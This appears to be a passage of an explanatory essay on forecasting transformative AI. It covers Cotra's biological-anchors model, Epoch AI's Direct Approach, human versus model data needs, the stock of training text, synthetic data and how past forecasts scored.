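Moore could measure recognizers that already transcribed some speech, but forecasters cannot measure a learning curve for AI that does most human work, because no such system exists. They instead assume a model size, often by analogy with the brain, and calculate how much training data a model of that size would need. From this they calculate how much computation the training would take and estimate when a developer will be able to afford it.

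### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind came from a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated what it would take to train *transformative AI* (TAI), meaning roughly a system that could speed up economic growth tenfold. Her main formula is

training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α.

*P* is the number of parameters, and *KP*^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs. Cotra's central values are *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8. *F* is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of experience, at human speed. *H* is the *effective horizon length*, the number of seconds of experience in one data point. Epoch AI defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. This can be judged after every token for a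 model that predicts text, but might take a year for a model that runs a company.

One of Cotra's examples is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as people do. She assumes 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations per second, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse in scale. The formula gives about 65 billion data points. If each is an hour of play, the model needs 7 million years of play and about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. For the same number of data points, the cost falls to about $65,000 with a horizon of one second and rises to $2 trillion with a horizon of one year.

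Cotra's central values for transformative AI are 10^16 operations per second and 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. With these values, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, published two years later, would give about nine times as many.

Cotra considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible and called its length her biggest source of uncertainty. She argued that it could be long because a transformative model must pick up new skills as efficiently as people do, and gradient descent has hardly improved in this respect for decades. Developers might have to train a model to *learn* well, as evolution did with animals, and it can take months or years to see which of two learners is better. But a shorter horizon may be enough, because people can reward good behaviour long before its consequences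 appear, and skills learned on tasks lasting minutes may carry over to longer ones.

A real task also mixes short and long horizons. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of about 150,000.

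### From computation to a date

Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020. The next table shows when a developer could meet each of Cotra's three requirements if effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew by a constant factor every year. The second column uses her central values. She calculated her medians for computation from whole ranges of values, and they are up to 20 times lower than the central values imply.

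| Horizon | Experience needed | Median number of operations | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 660 million years | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| 9 hours | 650 billion years | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| 1 year | 650 trillion years | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |

The longest horizon multiplies the computation by ten million but delays the forecast date by only 13 years at the slower growth rate and 7 at the faster one. An error in the growth rate can therefore shift the date as much as an error in the horizon.

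That is what happened, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten. The table uses the growth rates he compares. Cotra expected roughly 3.6-fold growth, while Epoch AI's later data show 10.7-fold growth. Her full forecast, a weighted average over several anchors, had a median of about 2053, which Alexander no longer finds plausible.

Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra expected about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy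 ones, such as matching the 2012 network.

The other anchors are based mainly on different assumptions about how efficiently a machine can learn. Under the *lifetime anchor*, a machine learns as efficiently as a child. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 in 32 years, and after some adjustments Cotra's median for this anchor is 10^28. She gave it little weight because machines were learning far less efficiently than people. The *evolution anchor* counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries, and its median is 10^41.

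### What critics and the author think now

Alexander credits Cotra with predicting that growing computation would drive progress. He also agrees with an early critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, that a complicated model's result can depend on one or two guesses. Another critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date than Cotra did. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, objected that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates.

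Correcting one input may not be enough to rescue the forecast. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure pushed such estimates towards later dates, but admits this is hard to disprove. If so, a forecaster who had known the true rate of algorithmic progress might have chosen other inputs differently. According to the blog Cold Takes, the method is useful for putting rough limits on the date, even though developers almost certainly won't build AI in the way the method assumes.

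In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. In March 2026, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya, 2026) that forecasts she had made about software engineering that January already felt much too conservative.

It is harder to judge whether Cotra was right about horizons. Her horizon is the length of experience behind each data point in training. Alexander argues that a horizon of seconds is too short because AI can already do tasks that take people hours, but he is describing the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. Current models get most of their data points from single tokens. If they can do tasks that take people hours, that is some evidence for her suggestion that skills learned over short horizons carry over to long ones.

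The longer horizons also face a physical limit. The steps of a training run have to happen in sequence, and each takes some minimum time. Epoch AI estimates that this limits a run on modern chips to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 operations. Cotra's figure for a nine-hour horizon is at least 300 times higher.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, tried to forecast advanced AI without relying on comparisons with the brain. Their method, which they call the *Direct Approach*, is described in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They asked how low a model's loss must be before a trained expert can't distinguish its work from a person's. If no expert can tell the difference over the length of a scientific paper, the model can write papers as well as the people it imitates.

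It works because the reducible loss is also roughly the average evidence per token, on a logarithmic scale, that a text comes from the model and not from a person. An ideal judge who starts undecided is 90% sure once the evidence adds up to ln 9, or about 2.2. To keep that judge less than 90% sure over a paper of 10,000 tokens, the model needs a reducible loss below 2.2/10,000, or 0.00022. Human experts overlook much of the evidence. If they need ten times as much text as the ideal judge, a reducible loss of 0.0022 is low enough.

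For 0.0022, with the best balance of model size and data, the Chinchilla formula gives a requirement of about 3 × 10^19 tokens using the published constants and about 1.6 × 10^17 using the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Fooling the ideal judge would take roughly 3,000 times as many tokens using the published constants and 500 times as many using the refit.

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound, because a model can be useful long before it is a perfect imitation. A program can write better code than a person even if any expert would recognise its style. But the bound depends on the curve holding far beyond anything the DeepMind team measured. By the published formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.25, over 100 times the target. The refit's estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, more than ten times the target.

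The method also assumes that a scaling law for the relevant work exists and that someone can supply the data. The loss on internet text is a poor guide to how well a model would do a job that people rarely write down. Developers also measure the loss on text written by people, but the judge reads text written by the model, whose earlier mistakes may have put it in situations unlike those in its training data. Forced detours had that effect on the models that planned routes through Manhattan.

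To estimate a date, Epoch AI combined the bound with projections of investment, chip prices and algorithmic progress in an interactive model. Epoch AI advises against taking the output literally and describes it as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict.

### How much data people need

Both methods largely take the inefficiency of current training for granted. Humans learn from far less data, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

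Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, which fits only the upper end of that range. Llama 3 was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times a person's 200 million words, ignoring the small difference between words and tokens. A model also learns dozens of languages and far more subjects than any one person, so the totals overstate how much more data it needs for the same skill. Even so, a gap of several orders of magnitude remains unexplained.

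Patel rejects the idea that evolution did most of the training before birth, on the grounds that the genome is too small to hold the result. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, whereas the parameters of leading models take up terabytes. Cotra's lower figure of 750 megabytes, which counts two bits for each of the genome's 3 billion letters, strengthens his argument. Patel thinks evolution instead found something like good training settings and good objectives, and that the knowledge comes from experience.

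This reply shows that babies aren't born knowing as many facts as a trained model. But a short program for learning could still greatly reduce the data they need, and evolution may have taken hundreds of millions of years to find one. That is the reasoning behind Cotra's long horizons. Patel's second, stronger reply is that an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, while a model that has already read the internet still needs many expert examples for each new skill.

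The word count also leaves out sensory data. Patel estimates that sights and sounds would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 30 tokens per second of video gives about 11 billion for 18 years of waking life, near the bottom of his range. Even 100 billion would be 1/150 of Llama 3's total. Patel adds that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, and concludes that sensory data can't be what makes people smart. But blind people still hear and touch things, so his example shows only that no single sense is essential. Whether someone could learn as much from words alone remains open.

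### Whether a larger model would close the gap

Patel also compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with the perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. Larger models do learn more from the same data, but he argues, correctly, that by the Chinchilla formula even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only a factor of about ten.

Suppose a developer has divided a training budget between parameters *N* and tokens *D* so that the loss is as low as possible. At that point *a* × *A*/*N*^*a* equals *b* × *B*/*D*^*b*, because otherwise shifting some of the budget would lower the loss. The size term is therefore *b*/*a* times the data term, and the reducible loss is (1 + *b*/*a*) times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be larger by that factor without raising the loss. The data term is proportional to *D*^(−*b*), so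 the model can manage with less data by a factor of

(1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*).

With *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. The exponents from the refit give about 7.

Many developers don't divide the budget this way. Llama 3 has few parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, so an infinitely large model could match it with about a twelfth of that text by the published constants, or about a thirtieth by the refit. Both reductions are far smaller than a factor of 75,000. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula describes transformers trained by gradient descent on text, so it doesn't rule out that a different learning method would give a machine a better curve too.

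### How much text there is

If models keep needing so much text, developers may run out of it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure counts only text good enough for training and allows for several passes over it. They gave an 80% chance that a single model would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032. Developers who train small models on extra text, as Meta did with Llama 3, would use it up sooner.

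This estimate revised one from 2022, when the group estimated that there were 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. They also found that repeating data a few times does little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. A September 2026 article in Silicon Canals still relied on the 2024 figure. Patel's range for leading models overlaps with that figure, although some of those models' training data is not public human text.

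The formulas suggest that an infinitely large model trained on the full stock of 300 trillion tokens would have a loss very close to the fitted floor. The data term would add about 0.04 with the published constants, or 0.01 with the refit. A real model's loss would also include the size term. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that enlarging models without adding text can bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in ordinary training computation before progress levels off. But the Direct Approach, with an expert ten times slower than the ideal judge, gives a data requirement of between 500 and 90,000 times the stock.

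A low loss on internet text also doesn't supply skills that the text hardly contains, and much of the present dispute is about those.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months to sell training data. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he argues that existing data sets barely cover most economically valuable skills and that AI companies will have to spend more than $100 billion to fill the gaps. On complex analyses in bioinformatics, one of the first fields he is working on, even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time. He thinks a recording of a good expert isn't enough, because it doesn't show how the choices the expert rejected would have turned out.

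Ho has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others describe the same problem. Patel writes that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts to write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Red teamers are experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The interview appears in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article on whether AI that does its own research could improve itself within months.

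Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), doubts it could happen that fast. Much of what such a system would have to know exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done, so even a more sample-efficient system would have no data to learn it from. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt to use them would fail, and such delays would add up to several years.

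Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects the need for data to stop being an obstacle to advanced AI. People can learn from little data, so efficient learning is possible and automated researchers may find an algorithm for it. A learner that had mastered many digital fields would then need only a little human data in each new one. Companies can also spend a lot on the problem. They already pay billions a year for outside data, and some guesses are that they use around 20% of their computation to generate data.

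Patel himself explains why inefficient training can still pay. A person who had to read every public program before writing one would never earn back the cost, because each person can do only one job at a time. A developer pays for training once and can run the result in billions of sessions. If teaching a model a skill cost $1 billion and customers used that skill ten billion times, training would add ten cents to the cost of each use. If they used it only a thousand times, training would add $1 million to each use, so rare tasks are left to whoever can learn them from a few examples.

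### Data that models make themselves

When a computer can check answers, a model can produce its own training data. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts on average. In a thousand attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one correct solution. The developer trains the model on only the correct solutions, which raises its success rate, so the next round produces more of them. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code works much like this, with hundreds or thousands of attempts per task. The new information comes from the checker, so the method doesn't need anyone to have written down the answers.

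Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that succeeds once in a trillion attempts has almost nothing to learn from, which is why, according to Patel, developers buy expert examples first. The method also needs a quick and reliable way to check results. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but it may take years to find out whether a legal strategy worked, and the result is only one data point. This long wait for each data point is Cotra's horizon problem.

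Model-generated training data can do harm if it isn't checked. In Fortune (2024), the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot warned about training models on the output of other models, though he also doubted that a shortage of text would hold the field back. In TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute warned of *model collapse*, in which outputs get worse as models learn from synthetic text. Rare cases disappear first. If a phrase makes up one in a million of a model's outputs, a sample of a million outputs will lack it 37% of the time, and a new model trained only on that sample can't learn it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the human text in the training data.

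In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. They still expected developers to get around the data shortage through synthetic data, other kinds of data or more efficient learning.

### How the forecasts scored

So far, arguments that AI would soon slow down have done badly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Todd, more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026.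 It reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

These errors are evidence against inferring that progress will soon slow because data are scarce. They don't refute any specific estimate of the stock of text, since few of the forecasters were reasoning about data. Capabilities rose quickly in the years for which Epoch AI had first predicted a shortage, as developers filtered the web better, repeated text and trained models on problems with checkable answers. Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100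 billion by July. That supports Patel's point that expensive training can pay for itself.

A narrower argument about data scarcity has held up better. Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, told readers of The Decoder, much as Andrew Ho had argued, that models are improving fast in programming and mathematics, where rewards are clear and data plentiful, while their writing and simple logic stagnate or decline. Hunt is only about 40% confident in his broader pessimism. Todd's results can't show whether the narrower argument is right, because most of the forecasts were about benchmarks, which need answers that someone can check.
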